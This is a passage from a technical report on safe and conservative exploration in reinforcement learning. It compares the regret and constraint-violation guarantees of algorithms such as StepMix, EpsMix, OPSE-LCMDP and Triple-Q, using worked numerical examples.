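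The following table gives the proven limits on baseline episodes for ten states, two actions, five steps, δ = 0.05 and 10 billion episodes, with the running example's values for J_b, Δ and α. The last row sets the unspecified constant to one.

| Method | Evaluates untried policies? | Must know Δ? | Baseline episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUCBVI | Yes | No | 1.5 trillion |
| Q-learning, fixed budget | No | Yes | 2.7 billion |
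| Q-learning, fixed budget with Δ set to 0 | No | No | 9.5 billion |
| Q-learning, return-based test | No | No | 2.7 billion |
| Lower bound for any method | – | – | 28,000 |

The figure for CUCBVI exceeds the length of the run, even though CUCBVI's task is easier because the transitions it learns are the same at every step. The figure for Q-learning is about 97,000 times the lower bound. This is the product of a factor of 25 from the extra H² in B², 32 from the logarithm and 121 from the squared constant.

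These limits come from proofs, and the methods could rank differently in practice. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that tests based on lower bounds are too cautious in linear bandits, while a test using the true values would have almost the same regret as an unconstrained learner. Much of the extra regret in practice therefore comes from loose estimates, and the return-based test makes the estimates for past policies tighter. No one seems to have published an experiment using this test with Q-learning.

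Counterfactual estimates still help a learner choose what to try. When the budget is small, CUCBVI can run a promising candidate early because it has evidence that the candidate will earn something. The return-based test treats a small change to the baseline the same as a completely random policy. With α = 0.001, it requires 999 baseline episodes before the first exploratory one.

The reduction also allows long runs of bad episodes. In the first example, the 4,465 baseline episodes build up a budget of 357, which is enough for 496 consecutive episodes with zero value. Each of those episodes would violate the per-episode constraint.

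## Keeping every single episode above the floor

Savings from earlier episodes do not count towards the per-episode constraint, so neither the fixed budget nor the return-based test helps. Before running the next policy, the learner must establish that the policy's value is at least the floor.

### Mixing with the baseline

There is one way to know this without any data. Before each episode, the learner tosses a biased coin. With probability ρ it plays its own policy π for the whole episode, and otherwise it plays the baseline. The value of this mixture is

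ρJ(π) + (1 − ρ)J_b

If rewards are never negative, J(π) is at least zero, so with ρ = α the mixture is worth at least (1 − α)J_b, which is the floor. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The guarantee holds from the first episode for any learner, including Q-learning. It has no failure probability and doesn't require the learner to know J_b.

The drawback is the same as for a learner that never credits new policies with more than zero. Regret grows by at least 0.18 per episode forever, however good the learner's own policy becomes.

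To raise ρ, the learner needs a lower bound L on the value of its own policy. As long as L is below the floor, the largest safe probability is

ρ = αJ_b / (J_b − L)

| Lower bound L | Probability ρ | Average loss per episode if π is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 0 |

Weak evidence therefore helps little. A bound of half the baseline's value only doubles the probability of exploring.

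A single coin toss must decide who controls the whole episode. If the learner tossed a new coin at every step, the baseline would control all H steps with probability (1 − ρ)^H, and without further information only those episodes count. For five steps, ρ could then be at most 2.1 percent.

### StepMix

StepMix, the model-based algorithm of Li and colleagues, computes its lower bounds from estimated transition probabilities. It takes the floor as an input and does not need the value of J_b. The baseline's margin above the floor is κ = J_b − floor = αJ_b, which is 0.08 in the example. For simplicity, the paper assumes known rewards.

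In each episode, StepMix first estimates P̂_h(s′ | s, a) from its visit counts and computes an optimistic policy, much as CUCBVI does. It then builds H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate j follows the baseline for the first j steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, so the candidates range from the optimistic policy (j = 0) to the baseline (j = H), and neighbouring candidates differ at only one step.

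Next, the learner calculates upper and lower values, U and L, for every candidate. Writing P̂f for the average of f over next states under P̂, and n for the number of visits to (s, a) at step h, the lower value is

L_h(s, a) = max{ 0, r_h(s, a) + P̂L_{h+1} − 3√(Var(U_{h+1})β*/n) − 22H²β/n − (2/H) P̂(U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}) }

Here Var(U_{h+1}) is the variance of the next state's upper value under P̂. The factor β* grows only logarithmically, while β also contains a term proportional to S. The learner computes L_{h+1}(s′) by averaging the lower values of the actions in s′, weighted by the candidate's probabilities.

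The three deductions solve a problem from the previous section, where the narrow bonus of the refined UCB-VI covered only V*. The candidate's value function depends on the data, so Li and colleagues compare it with a fixed one, the value of following the baseline for j steps and then acting optimally. The variance term and part of the second deduction cover the estimation error for this fixed function. The rest covers the difference between the two functions, which shrinks as the learner's estimates improve. The number of states therefore affects only a term that falls like 1/n, whereas CUCBVI's whole margin contains √S.

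That term is still large at first. With ten states, two actions, five steps and δ = 0.05, 22H²β/n takes about a million visits to fall to 0.1.

The learner then finds the smallest j for which candidate j's lower value in s_1 reaches the floor:

1. If j = 0, it plays the optimistic policy.
2. If j is between 1 and H, it mixes candidate j, which passes, with candidate j − 1, which fails. It gives the failing candidate the probability ρ = (L_pass − floor) / (L_pass − L_fail).
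3. If no candidate passes, it plays the baseline.

Suppose H = 3 and the lower values of candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 0.78, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20. Candidate 2 passes and candidate 1 fails, so ρ = 0.03/0.15 = 0.2. The learner follows the baseline at the first step. At the second step, it takes the optimistic action with probability 0.2 and the baseline's action otherwise. At the third step, it follows the optimistic policy. The mixture's lower value is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.72.

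This average is valid because the two candidates differ at only one step. Both reach that step with the same distribution of states and behave identically afterwards, so the mixture's value is the weighted average of theirs. Mixing action probabilities at several steps would create new combinations of actions, so the value would no longer be that weighted average.

The two-step example from the section on Q-learning's bounds shows how the probability of playing the optimistic policy changes with data. The baseline, "safe", ends the episode, so only candidate 0 differs from it. Once the baseline's lower value is close to 0.8, a learner without data on "go" gives the optimistic policy a lower value of zero and plays it with a probability of about 0.1, the same as with no estimate at all. If the optimistic policy is "go, then b" and p = 0.1, its lower value rises towards 0.9 with more data,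 and the learner can play it in every episode once that value passes 0.72. If p = 0.9, the lower value stays below 0.1 and the probability below 0.115.

### What the constraint costs

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, StepMix satisfies the constraint in every episode and has regret of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ(1/κ² + S/κ)

up to logarithmic factors, where Δ = J* − J_b. The first term is the best possible regret without a constraint. The second is a fixed start-up cost of estimating the model. The third is the cost of the constraint, which is Δ multiplied by a bound on the number of episodes in which the learner plays something other than the optimistic policy.

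Another quadratic argument bounds that number. When the learner mixes two candidates, the mixture's lower value is exactly the floor. Its upper value is at least J_b, because following the baseline for a while and then acting optimally is at least as good as following the baseline throughout. The two values therefore differ by at least κ. Over n such episodes the differences total at most about √(H³SAn) + H³S²A, so n is at most on the order of H³SA/κ² + H³S²A/κ.

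Ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows about 700,000 cautious episodes in the example with ten states, two actions and five steps, and adds 140,000 to the regret. The constraint contributes more to the bound than ordinary learning does until K reaches about eight million.

Li and colleagues say that the third term matches, up to a constant, Yang and colleagues' lower bound for the weaker cumulative constraint. This is true only if the baseline's gap Δ is not much larger than its margin κ. The lower bound contains 1/[κ(κ + Δ)], so even without the S/κ term, the ratio between them is 1 + Δ/κ. This ratio is 3.5 in the example and grows as α shrinks.

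Older algorithms for constrained MDPs can also keep every episode within a limit, but their guarantees are weaker. DOPE, a model-based algorithm, has a regret bound of order √(H⁶S²AK)/κ, which in the example is about 440 times StepMix's first term. The margin κ scales the whole bound instead of adding a fixed term. This is partly because DOPE allows constraints on quantities other than the reward. The best permitted policy may then lie exactly at the limit, so the learner can never stop being cautious. In conservative exploration, a policy with a higher reward is automatically further above the floor, so caution becomes unnecessary once the learner is good enough.

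### EpsMix

Li and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm, EpsMix, which evaluates only the optimistic policy and the baseline. If the optimistic policy's lower value reaches the floor, the learner plays that policy. If only the baseline's lower value does, the learner picks one of the two at random at the start of the episode and plays it throughout. It picks the optimistic policy with probability ρ, set so that the weighted average of the two lower values equals the floor. If neither lower value reaches the floor, the learner plays the baseline to collect more data. With the lower values above, 0.20 and 0.78, ρ is 0.06/0.58, or about 10 percent.

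EpsMix has the same guarantee as StepMix, but Li and colleagues call it less conservative because the policy chosen by the coin flip may itself be below the floor. The two methods differ in this respect only by degree. StepMix randomizes at a single step, so the learner could make the choice before the episode without changing the distribution of returns, and one of its two candidates has also failed the test. However, that candidate follows the baseline for longer than the optimistic policy does, and its lower value in the example is 0.60, compared with 0.20 for EpsMix's.

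### Starting from a dataset

A company may have records of a procedure that works but no version of it that a program can run. For this case, Li and colleagues assume a dataset from an unknown behaviour policy μ whose value is above the floor. The learner first applies VI-LCB, a pessimistic planning method for fixed datasets, then uses the resulting policy as the baseline for StepMix or EpsMix.

The learned baseline may be worse than μ, so the proof allows for a loss of half of μ's margin above the floor, κ̄ = (J(μ) − floor)/2. With a dataset of order H⁵SA/κ̄² episodes, up to logarithms, StepMix still satisfies the constraint with high probability. Its regret bound is the same as before, but with κ replaced by κ̄ and Δ by Δ + κ̄, where Δ is now the gap between μ and the best policy. If μ has value 0.8, κ̄ is 0.04. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the dataset must then contain about 39 million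 episodes, and the regret term due to the constraint rises from 140,000 to 525,000.

### Experiments with StepMix and EpsMix

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on an MDP with five states, five actions and three steps, drawing the transition probabilities at random and each reward uniformly between 0 and 1. The baseline chose each action with probability proportional to exp(ηQ*_h(s, a)), so a larger η made the baseline better and more predictable. They ran each algorithm ten times and compared both with BPI-UCBVI, an unconstrained algorithm with the same leading regret term.

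StepMix and EpsMix never violated the constraint and eventually reached the optimal value, EpsMix slightly sooner. Both played the baseline at first, and for longer when the floor was higher. BPI-UCBVI also found the optimal policy but fell below the floor in early episodes.

Baselines learned from 5,000 episodes (with η = 10) or 8,000 episodes (with η = 15) worked nearly as well, with a floor of 2.2. The theorem would require far more data. Returns in this MDP cannot exceed 3, so κ̄ is at most 0.4, and H⁵SA/κ̄² is at least 38,000 before constants and logarithms.

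A second experiment, with four states, two actions and three steps, compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and a related method, OptPess-LP. None violated the constraint. DOPE was the first to stop following the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never stopped following the baseline, so its regret grew linearly.

These baselines make learning easier than the theory assumes. Because they take every action with positive probability, baseline episodes also provide data about alternatives.

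StepMix uses its transition model to compute the optimistic policy and to evaluate both the baseline and the other candidate policies. A Q-learner could instead get the optimistic policy from its upper table and evaluate the baseline from company records or the returns of past baseline episodes. It has no replacement for the model when evaluating the other candidates, because they change from one episode to the next and its table does not contain their values.

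### Larger state spaces

StepMix needs a table of transition probabilities. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* extends per-episode guarantees to linear MDPs, where the number of states can be very large. Its learner maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, the utility, above a limit in every episode. If the utility is the reward and the limit is the floor, the problem is conservative exploration.

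The algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, requires known features, a finite set of actions, a fixed starting state and a known safe policy whose margin κ is positive. The paper also assumes known rewards and utilities, but says that an extension to unknown ones is straightforward. In each episode, the learner fits three kinds of Q-function by regression on all its stored transitions: an optimistic one for reward, a pessimistic one for utility and a third that adds extra exploration to compensate for the pessimism. It then forms a policy that chooses action a with probability proportional to

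exp{ [Q_reward(s, a) + Q_extra(s, a) + λQ_utility(s, a)] / τ }

A larger λ gives the constraint more weight, and τ controls how random the choice is. This is a softmax policy.

The learner tests candidate policies by their pessimistic utility. If even the largest allowed λ fails, it plays the safe policy. If λ = 0 passes, it plays that candidate. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between a λ that fails and one that passes, and plays the last candidate that passed. The constraint therefore holds in every episode with high probability.

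The softmax also avoids the sudden switches between actions that complicated the linear version of LCBCE. Its probabilities change gradually with the fitted weights, so the usual proof of the error bounds works. For the same reason, a small change in λ has a limited effect on the utility, and it is enough to use a number of halvings proportional to H, up to logarithmic factors.

The paper shows that the learner plays the safe policy in at most about d³H⁴/κ² episodes, where d is the number of features. It does so only while it is uncertain about that policy's utility, and each such episode reduces the uncertainty. Afterwards, candidates close to the safe policy can pass the test. With one feature for each of 20 state-action pairs, five steps and κ = 0.08, the bound is about 780 million episodes before constants and logarithms.

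The regret is of order

H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/κ² + H⁴√(d⁵K)/κ

The first term is the regret of the unconstrained algorithm LSVI-UCB, the second comes from the safe policy, and the third is the regret that pessimism continues to add. In the example, the third is 6,250 times the first. The theorem covers utilities unrelated to the reward, so it does not use the advantage that let StepMix avoid such a factor. It is an open question whether a linear version for conservative exploration could avoid the factor too.

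The experiments used much smaller bonuses than the theorem requires. The tasks were a random MDP with five states, a media-streaming problem in which a base station fills a device's buffer using a fast or slow service, and a random linear MDP with 100 states and five features. Over ten runs of each, OPSE-LCMDP had no violations and stopped playing the safe policy after about 10,000 episodes. An earlier linear algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, which has no pessimistic test, kept violating the constraint. DOPE was also safe in the two small tasks, but its optimisation problem for the linear task would have needed matrices with at least ten billion entries.

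OPSE-LCMDP is model-free in the looser sense, since it never explicitly represents transition probabilities. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff called their algorithm model-free, and it uses the same kind of regressions. But OPSE-LCMDP is not model-free by Jin and colleagues' memory criterion, because it stores all its transitions and refits its regressions to them for each new policy. These linear regressions also amount to fitting a linear model, as with fitted Q-evaluation.

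### Finding a better baseline

A baseline with a small margin allows little exploration, so it can help to look for a safer one first. Zuo and Stradi (2026) do this in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, for small MDPs where the losses to minimise may change arbitrarily between episodes but the constrained costs have fixed averages. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, starts from a known policy with margin κ and looks for one whose margin is at least half of κ_max, the largest margin that any policy achieves.

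During the search, MA-OPS randomly picks either a candidate or the baseline at the start of each episode, as EpsMix does. It initially assumes that the candidate has the highest possible cost. If cost is defined as 1 − r, it therefore starts by picking the candidate with probability exactly α, the same as the mixture that needs no estimates.

After each episode with the candidate, the learner updates a set of plausible transition probabilities and uses it to calculate an optimistic estimate of κ_max and a pessimistic estimate of the new candidate's margin. The search ends when either this pessimistic estimate or the original baseline's margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of κ_max. The candidate then replaces the baseline, unless the original baseline met that threshold. If the example's reward defined the constraint, κ_max would be 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and the new baseline would be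 worth at least 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86.

Zuo and Stradi prove that the search takes on the order of 1/(κκ_max) episodes and that the total regret after K episodes is of order

√K/κ_max + 1/(κκ_max)

apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the MDP. They also prove a matching lower bound. Part of its proof uses an action with low loss whose cost is either exactly at the limit or slightly above it. A learner that cannot tell which must keep mixing in worse actions. This does not happen in conservative exploration, where the constraint concerns the reward itself, so the lower bound does not contradict StepMix's better result.

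MA-OPS is model-based, because both margin estimates depend on the set of transition probabilities. But replacing the baseline with a better policy doesn't itself require a model.

### Certifying a policy from its own returns

A Q-learner can estimate a policy's value by running that policy. Triple-Q, a Q-learning algorithm for constrained decision processes, does not do this, and its guarantee covers only the total violation. The calculations in the rest of this section are new and have not been peer reviewed.

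Suppose the learner freezes a policy π and plays it with probability α = 0.1, which is safe whatever its value. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average of n runs exceeds J(π) by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the learner needs

n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600 runs

and therefore about 6,000 episodes. If π averages at least 0.77 over these runs, its value is at least 0.72 with 95 percent confidence, and the learner may play it in every episode. If it averages 0.70, the bound is 0.65 and the learner may raise ρ to 0.53. The test needs no model and no archive, only a count and a running total.

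The failure probabilities add up when the learner tests many policies. To test 100 policies with a total failure probability of 5 percent, it needs about 1,520 episodes of each, or about 152,000 in all.

This works poorly with optimistic Q-learning, which may change its policy after every episode. Suppose the learner freezes "go, then b" in the two-step example with p = 0.9. Q-learning would normally stop choosing b after a few dozen trials, but the frozen policy takes b in about 540 of the 600 runs. If the learner instead keeps changing its policy, it has only one or two returns for each policy, and their average doesn't measure how well the next policy performs.

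Changing the policy less often is not enough. Suppose the learner changes it only when the visit count of some table entry has doubled. With ten states, two actions and five steps, it could go through about 2,000 policies in a million exploratory episodes. Testing each one for 6,000 episodes would take 12 million episodes. Many exploratory policies also have a true value below the floor, so no number of test episodes would certify them.

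### A baseline that improves with the table

The learner does not have to certify its exploratory policy if it can improve the policy it mixes with. The lower table of pessimistic Q-learning provides a suitable stored policy, π̂. As shown earlier, the table's value L_1(s_1) is a lower bound on the value of π̂, and this guarantee holds even though π̂ can change at any time.

Before each episode, the learner could choose to explore with probability α. If it explores, it plays the optimistic policy and updates both tables. Otherwise, it plays the baseline until L_1(s_1) exceeds J_b, and π̂ from then on. With high probability, the fallback policy is always worth at least J_b, so the mixture is worth at least (1 − α)J_b in every episode.

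The regret no longer grows linearly. The upper and lower bounds in Li, Shi and colleagues' tables differ by more than ε on at most a constant times H⁶SAℓ/ε² visits. Each exploratory episode starts with the action that has the largest upper bound, which is at least J*. Once the number of exploratory episodes exceeds the limit on visits, the bounds must have differed by ε or less on at least one of these first-step visits. L_1(s_1) was then at least J* − ε, and it never decreases.

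After k episodes, the learner has explored about αk times, so π̂ is within about √(H⁶SAℓ/(αk)) of optimal. Summed over K episodes, these losses are of order √(H⁶SAℓK/α). The exploratory episodes add only the ordinary regret of Li, Shi and colleagues' algorithm, so the total regret is of order √K. The learner stores its tables, the visit counts and π̂, in total on the order of SAH numbers, so it is model-free even by the memory criterion.

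The guarantee has the same weakness as EpsMix's because it applies to the mixture before the coin toss. One episode in ten uses an exploratory policy that could earn nothing. If an owner required whichever policy the coin selects to be above the floor, this learner could not explore until it had other evidence about its optimistic policy.

Progress could also be slow. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner in the example needs 7.8 million exploratory episodes before the proof guarantees that π̂ matches the baseline. If one in ten episodes is exploratory, that takes 78 million episodes in total, about 100 times the bound on the number of StepMix's cautious episodes.

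## Q-learning for constrained decision processes, and what its guarantees cover

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a requirement on a second total besides the reward. Each action earns a reward r_h(s, a) and also a utility g_h(s, a), again between 0 and 1. Write J_g(π) for the expected total utility of an episode played with π. The learner looks for the policy that

maximises J(π) subject to J_g(π) ≥ ρ

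for a given threshold ρ. In a delivery business, the reward might be profit and the utility the share of parcels that arrive on time. An upper limit on a cost fits the same form, because the learner can count 1 minus the cost of each step as utility.

Li and colleagues describe conservative exploration as a special case in which the utility is the reward and ρ is the floor. The baseline's margin is then κ = αJ_b, as before. Many guarantees for constrained MDPs depend on Slater's condition, the assumption that some policy has a positive margin.

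The constraint in conservative exploration matters only during learning, whereas a constraint on a separate utility can limit the learner permanently, as the comparison of StepMix with DOPE showed. This difference is important for Q-learning.

### Triple-Q

A common way to solve a constrained MDP is to add utility to the objective with a weight λ. For a fixed λ, the learner maximises J(π) + λ[J_g(π) − ρ], which is an ordinary MDP with reward r + λg. The learner then raises λ if the resulting policy's utility is below the threshold ρ and lowers it if the utility is above. When the MDP is unknown, the learner must adjust λ while it is still estimating values. If it changes λ too often, the value estimates never become accurate for the current λ, but if it changes λ too rarely, it spends a long time on bad policies.

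Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, solve this with an algorithm called Triple-Q. It divides the K episodes into frames of K^0.6 episodes and changes the price only between frames. The learner keeps a table Q for reward, a table C for utility, and a single number Z, the virtual queue. Both tables start at H and Z starts at zero. The algorithm then works as follows:

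1. In state s at step h, the learner takes the action with the largest Q_h(s, a) + λC_h(s, a), where λ = Z/K^0.2.
2. Once it has reached the next state s′ and chosen an action a′ there, it updates both tables:

   Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − η_t) Q_h(s, a) + η_t [ r_h(s, a) + Q_{h+1}(s′, a′) + β_t ]

   C_h(s, a) ← (1 − η_t) C_h(s, a) + η_t [ g_h(s, a) + C_{h+1}(s′, a′) + β_t ]

3. At the end of a frame, it sets Z to max{0, Z + ρ + ε − C̄}, where C̄ is the average of C_1(s_1, a_1) over the frame's episodes.
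4. It resets the visit counts and adds a further bonus to Q, capping the entries at H, so that the tables can adapt to the new price.

As in SARSA, the updates in step 2 use the entry for the action the learner takes next. The combined score determines that action, which may have neither the highest reward nor the highest utility. If each table's update used that table's own maximum, the tables would estimate totals that no single policy could achieve at once.

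The queue Z rises when the estimated utility C̄ is below ρ + ε. For example, if ρ = 0.5, ε = 0.02 and C̄ = 0.4, Z increases by 0.12. The term ε tightens the threshold ρ to compensate for the utility table's optimistic estimates, which start high and include a bonus. Wei and colleagues set ε to 8√(SAH⁶ι³)/K^0.2, where ι = 128 ln(√(2SAH) K).

They prove that the regret is of order

H⁴ √(SA) K^0.8 / κ

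up to logarithms, measured against the best policy that satisfies the constraint. They define the violation as

Violation(K) = [ρ − J_g(π_1)] + [ρ − J_g(π_2)] + … + [ρ − J_g(π_K)]

and prove that it is at most zero if K is at least (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/κ)^5 and at least e^(1/κ). This holds both on average over runs and with a probability that approaches 1 as K grows. The learner needs to know S, A, H and K but not κ, and it does not need a safe policy to start from. It stores two tables, the visit counts and a few running numbers, so Triple-Q is model-free even by the memory criterion.

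With ten states, two actions, five steps and κ = 0.08, the number of episodes required is about 10^57. Triple-Q needs far fewer in practice. Wei and colleagues report that in a grid world with a limit of six on the expected number of collisions, it learned a good policy within the limit after about 20,000 episodes.

### When the utility is the reward

Triple-Q has a problem when applied to conservative exploration. If g = r, the Q and C tables receive the same updates, except for an additional bonus that Q gets between frames. Without that bonus, the score Q + λC would equal (1 + λ)Q, and the same action would have the largest score for every λ. The learner could then fall far below the floor, and the queue could grow, without any effect on the learner's behaviour.

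In the ten-state example, the additional bonus is so large that both tables return to H at the start of every frame unless K exceeds about 7 × 10^17. For any shorter run, the tables are therefore identical and the queue has no effect. The algorithm is then just optimistic Q-learning that restarts from scratch every K^0.6 episodes.

The same is true of any method that relies only on a Lagrange multiplier λ, because the objective becomes (1 + λ)J(π) − λρ, and the policy that maximises it doesn't depend on λ. A multiplier can shift the balance between two different goals, but it cannot make a learner more careful about a single goal when the learner does not yet know which policies achieve it.

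### What "zero violation" means

Triple-Q's violation is a total up to the final episode, so good episodes can offset bad ones in any order. Suppose a learner plays ten episodes, the first two with policies worth 0 and the other eight with policies worth 1. The total is 8 and the floor requires 7.2, so Violation(10) is −0.8, which counts as zero violation. The cumulative conservative constraint must also hold at every earlier episode. In this example, it fails from the first episode through the seventh, when the total is 5 and the constraint requires 5.04. If the two bad episodes came last, the sequence would satisfy the cumulative constraint but still violate the per-episode constraint twice.

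When the utility is separate from the reward, Triple-Q's bad episodes tend to come early. Z is zero throughout the first frame, so the learner maximises reward and ignores utility. In a run of a million episodes, that frame lasts almost 4,000 episodes.

Violations can also continue after the learner knows everything about the environment. Suppose each episode has one step and two actions. The first action has reward 1 and utility 0, the second has reward 0.5 and utility 1, and the utility threshold is 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses each action half the time. Triple-Q always takes the action with the highest score, so with accurate tables it takes the first action when its weight on utility is below 0.5 and the second when the weight is above 0.5. It has to alternate between them to reach the required total utility. Its total violation can then be zero even though about half of its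 episodes use a policy with no utility.

### Adding an initial run of the baseline

A learner given a safe policy could follow it first to offset the early losses. Wei and colleagues do not consider this, but their proof contains the bounds needed to calculate how many episodes it would take. The following calculation is new and has not been peer reviewed.

By the update rule for Z, the shortfall in utility over one frame is at most

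K^0.6 × (increase in Z) + (overestimation of utility in the frame) − K^0.6 ε

For large K, the last term is bigger than the proven bound on the overestimation. The total shortfall over the frames played so far is therefore at most K^0.6 times the current value of Z. The proof shows that Z is at most of order HK^0.2/κ in every frame, so the shortfall at the end of any frame is at most of order HK^0.8/κ. An unfinished frame adds at most ρK^0.6. Each episode with the safe policy contributes κ to the budget, so starting with on the order of HK^0.8/κ² such episodes is enough to satisfy the constraint at every episode.

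An initial run therefore closes the gap, and regret still grows more slowly than K, but for K = 10^20 the run takes about 8 × 10^18 episodes in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the utility is the reward, the learner can instead use the fixed budget for ordinary Q-learning from earlier in the report. For the same K, that budget is 4.6 billion baseline episodes, including constants, and regret is of order √K instead of K^0.8. Triple-Q is therefore useful for protecting a quantity other than the reward, but for conservative exploration it is worse than the ordinary Q-learning it extends.

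### Linear features and other settings

*Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) added penalties for constraint violation to Q-learning before Triple-Q did. Its algorithm has regret of order T^(1/2+γ) and violation of order T^(1−γ/2), where the user chooses γ between 0 and 1/2. At γ = 1/3 both are of order T^(5/6), and changing γ to lower one raises the other. The learner must be able to query the constraint function.

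Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff extended the approach to linear MDPs in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (2022). In each episode, their learner fits one optimistic Q-function for reward and another for utility by regression on all past transitions. It then draws actions from a softmax of Q_reward + λQ_utility. After the episode, it raises λ if the estimated utility was below the threshold and lowers it otherwise, keeping it between 0 and 2H/κ. The algorithm therefore needs κ, or a lower bound on it, as an input.

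As in OPSE-LCMDP, the softmax prevents sudden switches between actions with nearly equal scores. If the utility is the reward, the two regressions are the same and such switches would do no harm. The Lagrange multiplier then only makes the softmax favor the highest-scoring action more strongly, so it does not protect a conservative learner here either.

Regret and violation are both of order √(d³H⁴K), an improvement on K^0.8. Tightening the threshold reduces the violation to zero for large K, but adds another factor of H to the regret. As in Triple-Q, good episodes can offset bad ones. Ghosh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a job-scheduling problem for 200,000 episodes and found that the total violation oscillated as it approached zero. They explain that the weight on the constraint also oscillates, which makes the learner cautious when violations build up and aggressive when they recede.

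*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) allows rewards, utilities and transitions to vary over time, as long as the total change stays within a limit. It proves sublinear regret and zero constraint violation for both tabular and linear-feature versions. For tasks without resets, *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh et al.) proves regret and constraint violation of order (dT)^(3/4) for an efficient algorithm.

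### Counting violations without offsets

To stop good episodes from cancelling bad ones, researchers add up only the positive shortfalls:

Violation_hard(K) = Σ_k max{0, ρ − J_g(π_k)}

This measure is called hard or strong violation, and the version that allows offsets is called soft violation. In the ten-episode sequence above, the hard violation is 1.44. Strong regret similarly counts only episodes whose reward is below the best permitted policy's. The distinction between strong and ordinary regret matters when the constraint is on a separate utility, because a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more reward than any permitted one. In conservative exploration, no policy earns more than J*, so ordinary regret equals strong regret.

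Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, bound the hard violation by searching for a suitable Lagrange multiplier λ before each episode. The learner starts at λ = 0, fits the Q-functions and checks whether the candidate policy's estimated utility reaches the threshold. If it doesn't, the learner raises λ slightly and refits, repeating this until the estimate reaches the threshold or λ reaches √K. The regret and the hard violation are both of order √(d³H⁴K), and the proof does not require Slater's condition.

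The search can be slow because, in theory, the step between successive Lagrange multipliers must shrink exponentially with the episode length H. In an experiment with H = 10 and K = 300,000 episodes, the steps would have to be smaller than 10^−80. Ghosh and colleagues used steps of 1/√(KH) instead, which can still require up to about 950,000 fits in a single episode. Their learner chose only feasible policies after about 150,000 episodes, while the violations of two algorithms that adjust the multiplier between episodes kept growing.

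The guarantee is also weaker than the per-episode constraint. The test uses an optimistic estimate of utility, so at first almost any policy passes it. In the two-step example, a learner with no data would estimate the value of "go, then b" at 2, far above the floor of 0.72, and would run it at λ = 0. A hard violation of order √K means that policies well below the threshold become rare, but it doesn't limit when they occur.

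For conservative exploration, any learner with low regret already has this guarantee. In the running example, the floor is 0.28 below the best policy's value, so an episode that falls short of the floor by v adds 0.28 + v to the regret. Since v is at most 0.72, the hard violation is at most 72 percent of the regret. If the regret is at most 20√K, then over a million episodes the hard violation is at most 14,400, and at most about 71,000 episodes fall below the floor. Ordinary optimistic Q-learning therefore has a hard violation of order √K without any price or constraint test.

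Recent work mostly improves the rates or widens the setting:

- *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (2026) presents APMPO, a model-free algorithm for large state spaces with compact features. It nearly matches the best possible rate if a safety margin exists and has sublinear guarantees without one.
- *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) adds only positive estimated violations to its price, so a good episode can't lower it. Its bound on regret and hard violation has the same leading term, √(d³H⁴K), plus √(dH⁵K) and a fixed term.
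- *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) chooses among controllers and also forbids offsets. On a quadrotor benchmark it settled within 1,000 episodes, compared with about 10,000 for the alternatives, which incurred more than half of their violation during that phase.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present ORAC, a deep actor-critic algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes. Such a limit would rule out the first section's robot policy, which breaks a leg in one episode out of ten, because the policy earns nothing in its worst tenth of episodes. During training, however, ORAC explores using a deliberately low estimate of this cost. McCarthy and colleagues chose this because a more cautious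 learner got stuck in a maze and never reached the goal. The evidence for ORAC is experimental.

The table compares the main algorithms, with logarithms and constants omitted.

| Algorithm | Assumptions | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-Q (Wei and colleagues) | Finite table, margin κ, very large K | H⁴√(SA)K^0.8/κ | Zero, soft |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022 | Linear MDP, known margin κ | √(d³H⁴K) | Same order, or zero for large K; soft |
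| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | Table or linear features, limited change over time | Sublinear | Zero, soft |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | Linear MDP, no margin needed | √(d³H⁴K) | √(d³H⁴K), hard |
| APMPO | Compact features; margin needed only for the better rate | Near-optimal, or sublinear without a margin | Near-optimal, or sublinear without a margin; hard |
| ORAC | Neural networks | Experiments only | Limit on worst-case average cost |

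### Why a pessimistic estimate is unnecessary

Triple-Q needs only the average utility of the policies it has just played to update the weight it puts on the constraint, so it doesn't have to predict the value of an arbitrary policy. Its tables provide this average because they follow the learner's own actions, and the proof bounds their total error over each frame. If the estimate for a particular policy is far too high, the learner runs that policy, the estimate falls, and the weight rises in a later frame.

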